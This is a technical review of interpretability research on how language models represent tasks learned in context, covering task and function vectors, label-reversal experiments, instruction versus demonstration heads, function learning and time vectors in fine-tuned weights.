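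*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, a Google DeepMind study, found a similar pattern in Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Some prompts demonstrated a chain of different tasks on successive words, such as a chain beginning with an antonym. A vector taken from the colon before the answer restored the first task but mostly failed to restore the later ones. When the whole answer repeated one task, or the task was to rearrange a list, one vector sometimes stayed effective to the end.

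In a chain of tasks, the vectors for the later tasks formed at the commas between the answers. Injecting vectors only at the commas did not restore the whole chain, and the researchers suspect that the information is spread over the colon and the commas. The vector for antonyms at the start of a chain also differed slightly from the vector for antonyms alone, perhaps because it contained some information about what came next, or just because the words in the prompt were different.

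Dividing tasks in this way is practical for a model because, as *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) points out, the number of composite tasks grows exponentially with the number of steps. With 100 skills and three steps there are a million combinations, far too many to learn separately.

A single vector can sometimes handle a compound task. Todd and colleagues' composed vector for "the capital of the last country" combined two operations that both contributed to the same one-word answer. But a single vector can't replace the demonstrations when the answer has several parts that require different operations. The formula f(x; A(S)) might still hold for each part, but the model would have to compute a new A(S) each time, and it could do so only because the demonstrations are still in the prompt.

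### When a usable vector appears

The Google DeepMind researchers also examined where in the prompt the model forms a vector that works when they transplant it. Their prompts alternated lines beginning with "Q:" and "A:". On 12 of 14 simple tasks, the vector from the colon after the last "A" improved with more demonstrations, roughly in step with the model's own accuracy. The exceptions were counting the colours and counting the fruits in a list of three words. The models got better at these tasks with more demonstrations, but even after 32, the vectors recovered less than half of normal accuracy. Counting requires the model to keep track of intermediate results, which it may not condense into one state.

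The researchers then repeated the experiment with the other tokens that occur in every example: "Q", the colon after it, the line break and "A". They moved each token's state to the same token in a prompt without demonstrations. On most tasks this had almost no effect, so the usable vector seemed to appear just before each answer and then disappear until the next one.

But the hidden states at all these tokens indicated which task the prompt contained. Once the prompt included at least one complete example, a linear probe on any of these tokens almost always picked the right task out of 14. It stayed accurate on a subset of tasks with the same vocabulary, so it was not just recognising words such as country names. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* therefore distinguishes a stable signal of the task's identity from a short-lived representation that can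 make the model perform the task.

The task vector is usable only at some positions in the prompt, but it remains available afterwards because later heads can still attend to the colon of an earlier example. The gaps may occur simply because the model needs the task only where it has to predict an answer. After "Q", for example, the next token is always a colon, so knowing that the task is about capitals doesn't help predict it. The researchers similarly suggest that training encourages models not to set up a task before they need it.

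The contrast is less sharp than these results suggest, because the place of injection also matters. Moving the state from the colon after "Q" to the colon before the answer partly restored the task. Some of the usable information was therefore already present at the earlier colon, but it had little effect there.

### Negated sentences

Negation is a harder test of whether a vector captures a general rule. In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) asked whether vectors from ten demonstrations work on negated sentences with new combinations of words. The two tasks, which used sentences from reviews, were to find the negation word and to find its scope, the part of the sentence it applies to. In "I do not call customer service often", the scope is "call customer service often".

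The tests on GPT-J and Qwen3 4B used sentences that each model had answered correctly with demonstrations. With the vectors, GPT-J found the negation word in about 90% of these sentences and Qwen3 in about 80%. The models found the scope of the negation in between 0% and 50%, depending on the model, the method and the form of the answer. Task vectors generally did better than function vectors on scope, perhaps because a task vector replaces a state and so removes earlier computations, while adding a function vector leaves them in place.

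The success with negation words doesn't show that a vector represents the meaning of negation, even if it carries over to new sentences. The data contained only "not", "no" and "n't", so a vector could work by making these three words more likely, and the model would then only have to choose the one in the sentence. With demonstrations, the models found the right word 62–64% of the time, no better than the study's simple baseline of 65%.

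The failure on scope is also hard to interpret. Yanaka and Yamamoto suggest that extracting several words may be difficult, or that the models do not understand scope well enough. The first explanation can't be complete, because the vectors also had little effect when the answer was only the last word of the scope ("often"). But the models did poorly on this version even with demonstrations. GPT-J scored 24.5% and Qwen3 scored 32.6%, compared with 56.9% for the baseline. If a model has not learned the task from the demonstrations, its hidden states contain no good task vector.

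Qwen3 writing out the full scope is a better case, since it was right 76% of the time with demonstrations, compared with 56% for the baseline. The vectors still recovered at most about half of that performance. So a model can do a task fairly well from demonstrations even when neither method finds a vector that conveys it reliably.

### Demonstrations and written instructions

If a vector represents the task itself, it should also appear when the prompt gives an instruction, such as "Map a country to its capital city", instead of examples. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues tested this in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025). They used 50 tasks, mostly from Todd and colleagues, and 12 Llama and OLMo 2 models with one to eight billion parameters. They had a much larger Llama model write instructions for each task and kept the five that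 worked best.

To find the important heads, they needed prompts that lacked the instruction but were otherwise similar. The prompts had no answers to shuffle, so they replaced the instruction with random tokens of similar probability, ordinary text, or an instruction for a different task. They otherwise followed the procedure of Todd and colleagues, and the instruction vector combines the 20 heads with the largest effect.

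In the best models, adding this vector to a bare query raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50%. The vector reproduces only part of the instructions' effect, since Llama 3.1 8B Instruct reached 85% when given the instructions themselves.

Instructions and demonstrations mostly selected different heads. The top 20 heads for instructions and the top 20 for demonstrations had seven in common in each version of Llama 3.2 3B, and four in each version of Llama 3.1 8B. Two random sets of 20 from the 8B model's 1,024 heads would share only 0.4 heads on average, so an overlap of four is about ten times what chance would produce.

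The cut-off at 20 heads may also exaggerate the difference. The top demonstration heads had on average two to five times the effect of the top instruction heads, which suggests that the model spreads its response to an instruction over more heads. When many heads have similar small effects, chance partly determines which of them reach the top 20.

Davidson and colleagues also added both vectors after the same layer. In three of the four models they focused on, this worked better than adding either one alone. Adding the same vector twice sometimes worked just as well, so part of the benefit came from making the intervention stronger. But doubling a vector was less effective when they chose the best layer for each model, or when they tested vectors in a different kind of prompt from the one they came from. Each vector therefore probably contains something the other lacks, but the study does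 not establish how much this adds to the benefit.

Another experiment fits the look-up idea well. Instruction vectors worked better in post-trained models than in base models. But when the researchers added a vector from a post-trained model to its base version, accuracy rose substantially in the Llama 3.1, Llama 2 and OLMo 2 models, nearly to the level of the post-trained model. These base models could already respond to the vector, so post-training must have mainly improved how a model produces it from an instruction. Llama 3.2 showed little or no benefit.

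More direct evidence for separate mechanisms comes from disabling heads. *Causal Head Gating* (2025) fits a mask that suppresses certain heads so that a model loses one ability and keeps another. The researchers fitted the mask on five tasks and tested it on a sixth, forming plurals. When they tried to remove only the ability to follow instructions, accuracy with instructions fell from 98% to 0%, while accuracy with demonstrations fell only from 98% to 92%. When they tried to remove only the ability to infer the task from demonstrations, accuracy with demonstrations fell to 0%, but accuracy with instructions also fell, to 21%. The model can therefore infer this task from demonstrations without the heads it needs for instructions, but following instructions seems to depend partly on heads that demonstrations also use.

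### Heads that name the task

A common representation could still exist elsewhere despite the low overlap between function-vector heads. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for heads whose output describes the task in words. They applied the logit lens to each head and called it a "lexical task head" if, in at least 10% of prompts, at least one of its ten highest-ranked tokens matched a list of words for the task. One head in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct promoted "cities" when the task was to name a capital, whether the prompt was a list of examples or "The capital city of Japan is". It promoted "companies" when the task was to name a product's maker.

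On average, 73% of the lexical task heads for a task were the same for instruction prompts and demonstration prompts. The criterion ensures that these heads produce similar words, but it does not guarantee this overlap. To test whether the heads' outputs were also interchangeable, the researchers averaged them over each kind of prompt separately, scaled them up and put them into a bare query such as "Japan:". Outputs from both kinds of prompt improved the answers by similar amounts. Outputs from a related task, naming the currency, did not have this effect.

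This seems to contradict the function vector results, but the two studies select heads differently. The function vector study chooses the heads with the largest effect on the answer, while the study of lexical heads chooses heads with a readable output. A model could have a common signal that names the task and others that depend on the form of the prompt. The lexical heads recovered 10–90% of performance, depending on the task, so they are rarely the whole mechanism. On three two-step tasks, such as finding the capital of the country where a park is located, activating the heads for both steps recovered 12–50%.

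The common signal may also explain why wording matters. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on antonyms varied by up to a factor of four between prompts. Zhuonan Yang and colleagues found that successful prompts activated more of the lexical heads, and more strongly. Increasing the heads' output fixed some of the prompts that had failed. In these cases, different wordings seem to signal the same task with different strength, whereas Chollet took sensitivity to wording as a sign that each phrase points to a slightly different program.

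Ambiguous examples can also strengthen a competing task. After "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea", the model answered "Bluesmobile" with "America" instead of "Dodge", because the second example fits both "who made it" and "which country is it from". Such prompts activated the heads for naming the maker less and the heads for naming the country more.

### Putting a whole instruction into one vector

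A single vector might fail on complex tasks because it has too little room for the information. Ardoin, Einsele and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation*, provide evidence against this explanation. They ran a written instruction through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and collected the hidden states h_i of all its tokens at layer 12. A small trained network gave each token a weight w_i, and the weighted sum became the vector:

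v = Σ_i w_i h_i

They then gave the model a new prompt with a meaningless placeholder and a query, and replaced the placeholder's state at layer 2 with v. On eight kinds of task from the training data, with new wordings and queries, accuracy was 85.4%, compared with 86.9% with the full instruction and 34.0% with no instruction. On three kinds of task that were not in the training data, accuracy with the vector was only 63.0%, compared with 95.0% with the full instruction and 18.5% with no instruction.

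The method also worked for single questions. The researchers compressed a question such as "Which of the following is a primary color?" into one vector and gave the model only the four possible answers. It chose the right one for 77% of new questions, compared with about 25% for guessing. So a vector can hold something more specific than a familiar task such as "name the capital". Lack of room is therefore unlikely to be the main reason the vector at the arrow fails on the car records. It is more likely that the model does not normally gather the whole task at that position. Like the experiments with other fitted vectors, this one shows that a model can use such a vector, but not whether it forms one by itself.

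### Geometry that changes with the context

If models use directions as addresses, it matters whether a direction keeps its meaning as the context grows. One way to study this is to treat the hidden states of successive tokens, x_1, x_2 and so on, as points on a path. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, measured how sharply this path turns. With v_k = x_(k+1) − x_k for the step from one token to the next, the angle is

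c_k = arccos( (v_(k+1) · v_k) / (|v_(k+1)| |v_k|) )

A straight path has angles of zero. The researchers defined "straightening" as the drop in average angle from the first layer of Gemma 2 27B to later layers.

In one test, the researchers arranged 36 common words on a hidden six-by-six grid and gave the model a random walk between neighbouring words. As the walk got longer, the model got better at predicting which words could come next, and the path of its representations in the middle layers became straighter. The two changes correlated closely, but this does not show that one causes the other, because both grew with the length of the walk and the researchers did not intervene on the path itself.

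Demonstrations had a different effect. As their number increased, the path became straighter at the fixed tokens between question and answer, where the text is entirely predictable, but it did not change in the answers to questions about capitals. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that models have several ways of using context, and that which one they use depends on the context's structure. The result is compatible with task vectors, because a vector at the last token before the answer could convey the task without straightening the path that follows. But it is evidence against a single geometric account of all in-context learning.

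Conversations can change what a direction indicates. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate true from false answers to yes/no questions. The first version scored false answers as true once the user had declared an "opposite day" and the conversation included a few reversed answers. They therefore added such prompts to the training data to find a direction that remained reliable even when the model had to give wrong answers.

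This direction still reversed in longer conversations. After a discussion of whether the model was conscious, or one in which it claimed spiritual powers, the probe scored false answers to questions on that topic as more factual than true ones. Its scores for general science questions stayed about the same. Replaying a script written by another model had a similar effect.

Adding a direction to the hidden states could likewise have very different effects at different points in a conversation. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model adopts a role and represents what is true for that role. This would explain why a science-fiction story had a much weaker effect when the prompt clearly presented it as fiction. Alternatively, the probe may have found a direction for the answers that the model predicts in a given context, rather than one for truth. In either case, a direction found in short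 prompts may not have the same meaning after a long conversation. The experiment tested factual judgements, and nobody appears to have tested task vectors in this way.

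## Recognising a known task or learning a new one

If a model answers by looking up a stored procedure, the demonstrations only need to indicate which procedure to use, not teach it. Researchers can test this by changing the answers in the demonstrations. A model that only recognises tasks should still answer correctly when the demonstrated answers are wrong, as long as the task remains recognisable. It should fail when the demonstrations define a task that has no counterpart in its training data.

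### Random labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave models 16 demonstrations and replaced each correct label with a random one, so a positive film review might be labelled "negative". They tested six language models, with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions. Random labels usually lowered performance by no more than five percentage points, with an average loss of 2.6 points for classification and 1.7 for multiple choice.

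Other changes often lowered scores more. Replacing the input texts with unrelated sentences lowered them by 3–16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5–16 points when the model predicted the label from the text. Demonstrations containing only texts or only labels were little better than none. The demonstrations therefore seem to show the model what kind of text to expect, which answers to choose from and what format to use, while the model already associates praise with "positive". Min and colleagues conclude that their models do not learn new tasks from a prompt, if learning a task is taken strictly to mean learning the link between inputs and labels.

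The averages make this conclusion look stronger than it is. On many datasets, several models did little better than guessing even with correct labels, so random labels could not lower their scores much. With random labels, GPT-J lost nearly 14 points on a dataset of financial news. When every label was wrong, it lost nearly 10 points on classification. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, also found that reversing the labels usually made models significantly worse.

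Randomising the labels in a classification task is also a mild change, because the words "positive" and "negative" still reveal the task. In a list such as "big → small", the pairing shows that the task is antonyms. Shuffling the answers therefore lowered accuracy a great deal in Todd and colleagues' experiments, so a function vector had a lot of accuracy to restore.

### Reversed labels and meaningless labels

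A harder test is to reverse all the labels consistently, so that "negative" means praise. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues, 2023) did this with 16 demonstrations per label, but scored the answers against the usual labels. If a model's normal accuracy were 90%, it would still score 90% if it ignored the reversal and 10% if it followed it perfectly.

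OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it mostly followed the reversed labels. The largest of Google's PaLM models, with 540 billion parameters, fell to 31%, while small models stayed near or above chance. Wei and colleagues attribute the difference to size. The PaLM models are the best evidence for this, since they differ only in size. OpenAI's models are less clear evidence, because the sizes of the newer ones are not public and their training also differed. GPT-3 fell only to about chance, even with 175 billion parameters, so Wei and colleagues count it as a "small" model.

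The researchers also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", which have no usual meaning in these tasks. Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. On one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion parameters scored at about chance, and only the largest did well. Instruction tuning (further training on tasks phrased as instructions) had opposite effects on the two tests. It raised the smallest PaLM model's accuracy with "foo" and "bar" by 9.6 points, but no instruction-tuned PaLM model fell below chance with reversed labels.

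In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) used such changes to separate two abilities. Task recognition means identifying a familiar task and applying what the model already knows about it. Task learning means picking up a new mapping from inputs to labels. They measured recognition by using random labels, and learning by using numbers or other symbols as labels, reassigned for each prompt. They also removed all wording that described the task. The tests covered 16 datasets and three model families, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters.

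Recognition hardly improved with more demonstrations or larger models. Even the smallest GPT-3 model was about 10 points above chance with eight randomly labelled demonstrations. Learning improved with more demonstrations and larger models. In the largest models, arbitrary labels eventually gave better results than random familiar ones, and with 16 demonstrations the largest GPT-3 did as well with arbitrary labels as with correct, familiar ones.

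This is the same GPT-3 model that could not follow reversed labels, so its failure there doesn't mean that it could not learn a mapping. The labels' usual meaning probably interfered, and a Bayesian calculation shows how it could. Suppose the model initially assigns the usual meaning a million times the probability of the reverse, and gives each label a 10% chance of being wrong. Each reversed demonstration then multiplies the odds of the reversed meaning by nine. After six demonstrations the odds still favour the usual meaning by about two to one, but after eight they favour the reversed meaning by 43 to one, so a test that stops at six would miss the change.

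### Small models today

More recently, *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) returned to the question with eight smaller open models, which had 1 to 12 billion parameters and were given at most eight demonstrations. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For tasks with more than two labels, "reversed" means that each label stood for a different one.

| Task | No demonstrations: correct | Correct demonstrations: correct | Reversed demonstrations: correct | Reversed demonstrations: followed the reversal |
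|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 90.4% | 92.5% | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| Long film reviews | 92.4% | 93.7% | 48.4% | 51.6% |
| News topics | 76.0% | 85.6% | 43.9% | 20.8% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 60.9% | 77.6% | 58.9% | 27.0% |
| Whether two questions are duplicates | 40.6% | 78.4% | 71.6% | 28.4% |

On film reviews, the model scored near chance because it neither kept the old meaning nor adopted the new one. On duplicate questions, demonstrations raised accuracy by 31 points even though all their labels were wrong. This fits Min and colleagues' finding that demonstrations also help in ways that don't depend on correct labels.

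Krishna Kumar concludes that models of this size cannot override the meaning of labels, and emphasises a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero. But this rate counts answers that match both the true label and its reverse, which is impossible, so it would be zero for any model. The accuracies are more informative and don't show a fixed limit. On film reviews, accuracy fell by 5–10 points with one demonstration and by more than 40 with eight, and nothing indicates that the decline would have stopped there.

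*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports that a model came to follow reversed labels on financial news, but needed substantially more demonstrations than to adopt a persona. The study used one formula to predict the probability of the reversed label from the number of demonstrations and the strength of a vector added to the activations. The predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the model's behaviour on new cases. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), even models with little more than a billion parameters got better at tasks with reversed labels as the number of demonstrations grew. This improvement doesn't show that they followed the reversal reliably, because a model that starts with the usual labels gets most answers wrong and can improve just by guessing.

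### Heads for recognition and heads for learning

Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for the two abilities in separate attention heads. Each label has a vector in the output matrix, and a head raises a label's score to the extent that its output points along that vector. The recognition score is the length of the part of a head's output that lies in the space spanned by the label vectors. The learning score measures how far that part favours the right label over the others:

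recognition = |P a|, learning = average over wrong labels y′ of a · (u_y − u_y′) / |P a|

Here a is the head's output, P projects it onto the space of the labels, and u_y is the vector for the correct label y. Suppose the vectors for "positive" and "negative" are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the correct label is "positive". A head with output (3, 3, 0) has a recognition score of about 4.2 and a learning score of zero, because it promotes both labels equally. A head with output (2, 0, 5) has a recognition score of 2 and a learning score of 1.

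In Llama 3 8B, the two scores mostly selected different heads. The top 10% of induction heads ranked on average in the top 20% for recognition, but only around the middle for learning. This is unsurprising, because induction heads copy earlier labels whether or not those labels are right for the query.

"Recognition" here means finding only the allowed answers, not the procedure. With ordinary labels, the learning score also can't distinguish what comes from the demonstrations from what the model learned in pretraining. A head that favours "positive" for a good review gets the same score in either case.

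The two abilities may also interfere with each other. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) found that they competed during pretraining, and that stronger competition was associated with worse in-context learning. Adaptively combining two small models gave better results than one model with more than twice their parameters.

### New tasks from stored parts

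A strict version of look-up, in which each task has its own stored entry, cannot explain success with arbitrary labels. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are about a billion ways to choose one token for "positive" and another for "negative". The training text cannot have contained examples of sentiment classification with every such pair. The usual reply is that the model combines stored parts. It could first classify a review as positive or negative, then translate the result into the new label. Hahn and Goyal (2023) give this idea a theoretical basis in *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction*, arguing that in-context learning recombines operations found in ordinary language.

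Li, Hou and colleagues tested the reply with Llama 2 70B in *What Do Language Models Learn in Context?* (2024). They first replaced each label with a random token. With enough demonstrations, the model scored above 80% on average across three datasets and matched its normal performance on two of them. They then kept the labels and replaced the words in the input texts. The model did no better than chance, however many demonstrations it had. A simple statistical classifier trained on the same demonstrations scored about 50%, compared with 41% for guessing.

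Li and colleagues argue that a general learning algorithm should handle both changed labels and changed words, whereas a model that combines stored parts can handle only changed labels. Such a model can still classify the review when the labels change, but it has no stored procedure for garbled text. The result is good evidence against learning from scratch, but weaker evidence against a learner that starts from what the model knows about language, since the garbled text makes that knowledge useless too. The classifier's modest score also shows that there was little to learn from so few examples.

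To test the second step separately, the researchers gave the model only pairs of original and new labels. It learned natural mappings more easily than random ones. On a dataset with many categories, it scored 95.8% when the new labels were synonyms but only 59.8% when they were random, even though the right pair was always in the prompt and the model only had to copy it. Random mappings that were easier to learn alone also tended to be easier when combined with classification, with correlations of 0.34 to 0.42. The reply predicts this, but it would also happen if some tokens were hard to use as labels.

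*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) provides more direct evidence. It examines addition with results that are one too high, as in 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5. All six models tested learned to do this from examples in the prompt. Llama 3 8B and Phi-4 were almost perfect after eight examples, although the right answer never appeared in the prompt.

In Gemma 2 9B, the researchers traced the extra step to a small group of attention heads. At the answer "3" in "1 + 1 = 3", heads that attend to the previous token seem to register that the answer differs from the expected 2. Later heads carry this difference to the equals sign of the new sum. With 16 demonstrations, the model's accuracy on the altered task was 86%. When the researchers replaced the outputs of six of these later heads with their outputs from an ordinary addition prompt, accuracy fell to 0% and the model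 gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing six random heads had little effect.

Each head contributed a different part of the change. For example, one promoted the input plus one, while another suppressed the input. Adding the outputs of nine heads to a prompt such as "2=2, 3=" shifted the model towards answering 4. These outputs therefore work somewhat like a function vector, but in Llama 2 7B the heads were in layers 29 to 31, later than any of the function-vector heads that Todd and colleagues had found.

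The same heads helped Gemma add two, shift the letters of multiple-choice answers and shift letters in a simple cipher. They helped less with addition in base 8, where a 1 in the second column stands for eight. There, 13 + 35 is 50, but the model's usual addition gives 48, so both digits need correcting. Gemma made both corrections in only 16 of 100 cases and neither in 68. When only the last digit needed correcting, it succeeded in 14 of 100. When the ordinary sum was already right, the model kept it in 93 of 100. Ye and colleagues suggest that the model can add a fixed step to a stored procedure, but struggles to learn when the step applies.

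This result supports a weaker form of the look-up idea. Addition is clearly a stored part, and the heads that detect and apply a shift may be another. But the model has to work out the size of the shift from the prompt, just as it must work out the 3 in "multiply by 3". If stored parts include general methods for finding such values, combining them is hard to distinguish from learning. Pan and colleagues similarly conceded that what they call task learning in their own results might be an advanced form of recognition.

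### Functions drawn at random

Continuous functions are a more demanding case, because there are infinitely many of them and they have no familiar labels. Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, drew functions from Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. A kernel determines how strongly the function's values at two inputs are related, depending on the distance δ between them. The study used two kernels:

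smooth: k(δ) = σ² exp(−δ² / 2ℓ), rough: k(δ) = σ² exp(−δ / ℓ)

The first kernel produces smooth curves and the second jagged ones, and a larger ℓ makes the function's output change more slowly. For each kernel, the researchers used two values of ℓ and functions of one to four inputs, with 200 functions for each combination. The model received up to 49 noisy examples as plain numbers and had to predict the output for a new input.

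The standard of comparison was Gaussian-process regression, which predicts

ŷ(x) = Σ_i w_i(x) y_i

where the y_i are the outputs in the examples and the weights w_i depend on the distances between the inputs. If the regression uses the right kernel, no other method has a lower expected error. A second comparison was a nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the output of the closest example.

With more examples, the errors of three Qwen3 models generally fell towards those of the regression, and they were well below those of the nearest-neighbour rule. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter models did better than the 8-billion-parameter model but did not differ significantly from each other. Akata and colleagues conclude that the models fit functions and do not just repeat earlier examples.

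Beating the nearest-neighbour rule is weak evidence for this. According to the paper, the functions and the noise had the same variance, 0.001, so always answering zero would give an average error of about 0.036. The nearest-neighbour rule cannot do better even with an example that has exactly the same input, because it copies that example's noise. Coming close to the regression is stronger evidence, at least for functions of one input. With four inputs, the examples are usually so far apart that even an ideal learner could do little more than guess the average.

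The result also depends on the model. Among the Llama models tested, only the 70-billion-parameter model ever beat the nearest-neighbour rule, and the Mistral models did very poorly. Further training on smooth functions brought the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model closer to the regression, so a model's weights affect how well it learns from a prompt.

As in the regression tasks for small transformers, the model may have stored a general method without storing each function. Here the method would estimate values between known points. The formula f(x; A(S)) is also less useful here. Gaussian-process regression compares each query with all the examples, so a summary A(S) would have to keep nearly everything in the prompt. This task is more naturally described as looking things up in the demonstrations than in the weights.

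### Puzzles designed to be unfamiliar

Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to measure adaptation to unfamiliar tasks. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids (the demonstrations). The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid (the query). Because the rules differ from puzzle to puzzle, Chollet expected systems that only fetch stored procedures to do badly.

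This seemed to be the case for the harder second version of the test in May 2025, when Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that OpenAI's o3 solved 3% of the puzzles. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had solved 95.8%, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Current systems can therefore adapt to tasks of this kind.

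Like the results on the other versions of the test, these scores don't show whether Chollet's program database describes a single pass through the network, because both systems reason at length before they answer. To find out, researchers would have to give a model the same puzzles, make it answer without writing anything first, and test whether one vector from the example pairs could replace the pairs.

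## Time as a direction in the weights

The vectors in the experiments with demonstrations are all activations, but people have also read a finding about weights as a sign of stored directions. In 2023, researchers fine-tuned a language model separately on text from different years and found that the changes to its weights were more alike for neighbouring years than for distant ones. The implications for a model's knowledge of time depend on what a difference between two sets of weights can represent.

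### Adding and subtracting fine-tuned models

Ilharco and colleagues reduced GPT-2's toxicity by subtracting a weight-difference vector (fine-tuned minus pretrained weights). They also tried the method on CLIP, a model that matches images to text. They fine-tuned CLIP on each of eight tasks, such as recognising traffic signs, and subtracted a multiple of each resulting vector from the original weights. In the largest version of CLIP, average accuracy on the subtracted task fell from 64.8% to 19.0%, while accuracy on general image recognition fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%. Subtracting random vectors of the same size lowered general accuracy by the same amount but left average accuracy on the eight tasks at 60.9%.

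Adding task vectors combines skills. A model with two vectors added kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of two separately fine-tuned models, and the best model with all eight added kept 91.2%. Vectors for different tasks were usually nearly at right angles to each other, which may be why they interfered so little. Related tasks, such as two that required reading digits, had more similar vectors. All the models started from the same pretrained weights. Networks that start from different weights can do the same job with their parts arranged differently, so subtracting one network's weights from another's, entry by entry, may mean little.

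*On Task Vectors and Gradients* (2025) explains what such a vector summarises. If fine-tuning consists of a single step of gradient descent on the whole dataset, the vector is

τ = −η ∇L(θ_pre)

where η is the step size and ∇L is the gradient of the average loss, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. For longer training this holds only approximately, though in the paper's vision experiments the first pass through the data largely determined the final direction.

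Now suppose the dataset is the text of year t, and p_t(x) is the share of that text made up of passage x. The average loss is a weighted sum over passages, so the vector is too:

τ_t = −η Σ_x p_t(x) ∇ℓ(x)

where ∇ℓ(x) is the gradient of the loss on passage x. Years with similar text must then have similar vectors. If the text of 2014 were an even mixture of the text of 2012 and 2016, its vector would lie exactly halfway between theirs. Any gradual change in the text would produce this pattern, even in a model with no concept of a date.

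### A vector for each year and month

Nylund, Gururangan and Smith (2023) introduced time vectors in *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models*. They used T5, an older Google model, in three sizes of up to three billion parameters. For each year from 2012 to 2016, they fine-tuned T5 on about 67,000 news articles, then subtracted the pretrained weights from the fine-tuned weights to get that year's time vector. They did the same for two tasks with labelled data, summarising news articles (2012–2016) and judging whether a Democrat or a Republican wrote a tweet (2015–2020).

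They measured performance on news text by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 14 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 14 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. For political affiliation they used the F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1.

Performance declined roughly linearly as the gap between the years of the fine-tuning data and the test data grew, but the rate varied widely by task. In the largest model, each additional year worsened news perplexity by about 0.5% and F1 for political affiliation by about 7.7%.

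The similarity between vectors followed the same pattern. For news perplexity, the correlation between the cosine similarity of two years' vectors and the loss of performance was −0.87 in the smallest model, −0.74 in the middle one and −0.80 in the largest, negative because more similar vectors go with lower perplexity. For the labelled tasks, where higher scores are better, the correlation was between 0.63 and 0.67. Similarity therefore accounts for 54–75% of the variation in news perplexity and 39–45% in the labelled tasks. The gradient formula predicts this kind of relationship, because similar text makes the vectors alike and also makes a model trained on one year better at the other.

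Nylund and colleagues also fine-tuned the smallest T5 on 58 separate months of news and tested each model on every month. Each model did best on its own month, and models did slightly better on the same calendar month in other years than on months that shared neither the year nor the name. On a scale where zero is the average perplexity for a month, models averaged −4.36 on their own month, 0.04 on the same month in another year, and 0.77 on months that shared neither. The cosine similarities between the monthly vectors also show this small yearly cycle.

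News covers holidays, sports seasons and weather that recur every year, and articles often name the current month. Either could produce the cycle without the model representing a calendar.

### Mixing two years

If the vectors for 2015 and 2020 lie on opposite sides of those for the years between, a mixture of the two should suit the intermediate years. Nylund and colleagues computed

τ = α τ_first + (1 − α) τ_last

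and added the result to the pretrained weights. With α = 0.5, this is the average of the two vectors. The table shows the largest model's average performance on the years between the first and the last. ROUGE-L measures how far a summary overlaps with a reference summary.

| Model | News perplexity (lower is better) | News summaries, ROUGE-L | Political affiliation, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on the first year | 13.92 | 38.56 | 0.689 |
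| Fine-tuned on the last year | 13.84 | 35.09 | 0.697 |
| Average of the two | 13.77 | 38.86 | 0.777 |
| Best mixture for each year | 13.75 | 40.11 | 0.794 |
| Fine-tuned on the right year | 13.65 | 42.36 | 0.834 |

For political affiliation, the average closes 58% of the gap between the better of the two models and a model fine-tuned on the right year, although it contains nothing learned from 2016 to 2019 data. For news perplexity, it closes 37% of the gap, but that gap is only 0.19, so the improvement from 13.84 to 13.77 makes almost no practical difference. For summaries, it closes 8% of the gap.

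Averaging two fine-tuned models can also improve performance for reasons unrelated to time, but that benefit would not make the best proportions depend on the date. The proportions are therefore better evidence than the averages. The best mixture for 2013 contained more of the 2012 vector, and the best one for 2015 contained more of the 2016 vector. Mixtures of January and December vectors showed the same pattern for the months between.

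The large gain for political affiliation may come from changes in the shares of Democrats and Republicans in the dataset, a simpler cause than changing language. Shin, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *TARDIS*, reused the published models and found that these shares changed sharply from year to year. Suppose Democrats wrote 30% of the tweets in 2015, 50% in 2017 and 70% in 2020. A model fine-tuned on 2015 would lean towards answering "Republican" and one fine-tuned on 2020 towards "Democrat". Their average would lean neither way, which matches the even split in 2017 even if the language of politics had not changed.

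Shin and colleagues tested something similar with activations. They took the difference between the average hidden states for two periods and added it to the hidden states. This helped more when they made the class shares differ more between the periods. Their result doesn't show how much of the gain from mixing weights comes from differences in class shares. Repeating the interpolation on data with equal numbers of examples from each party in every year could help measure this.

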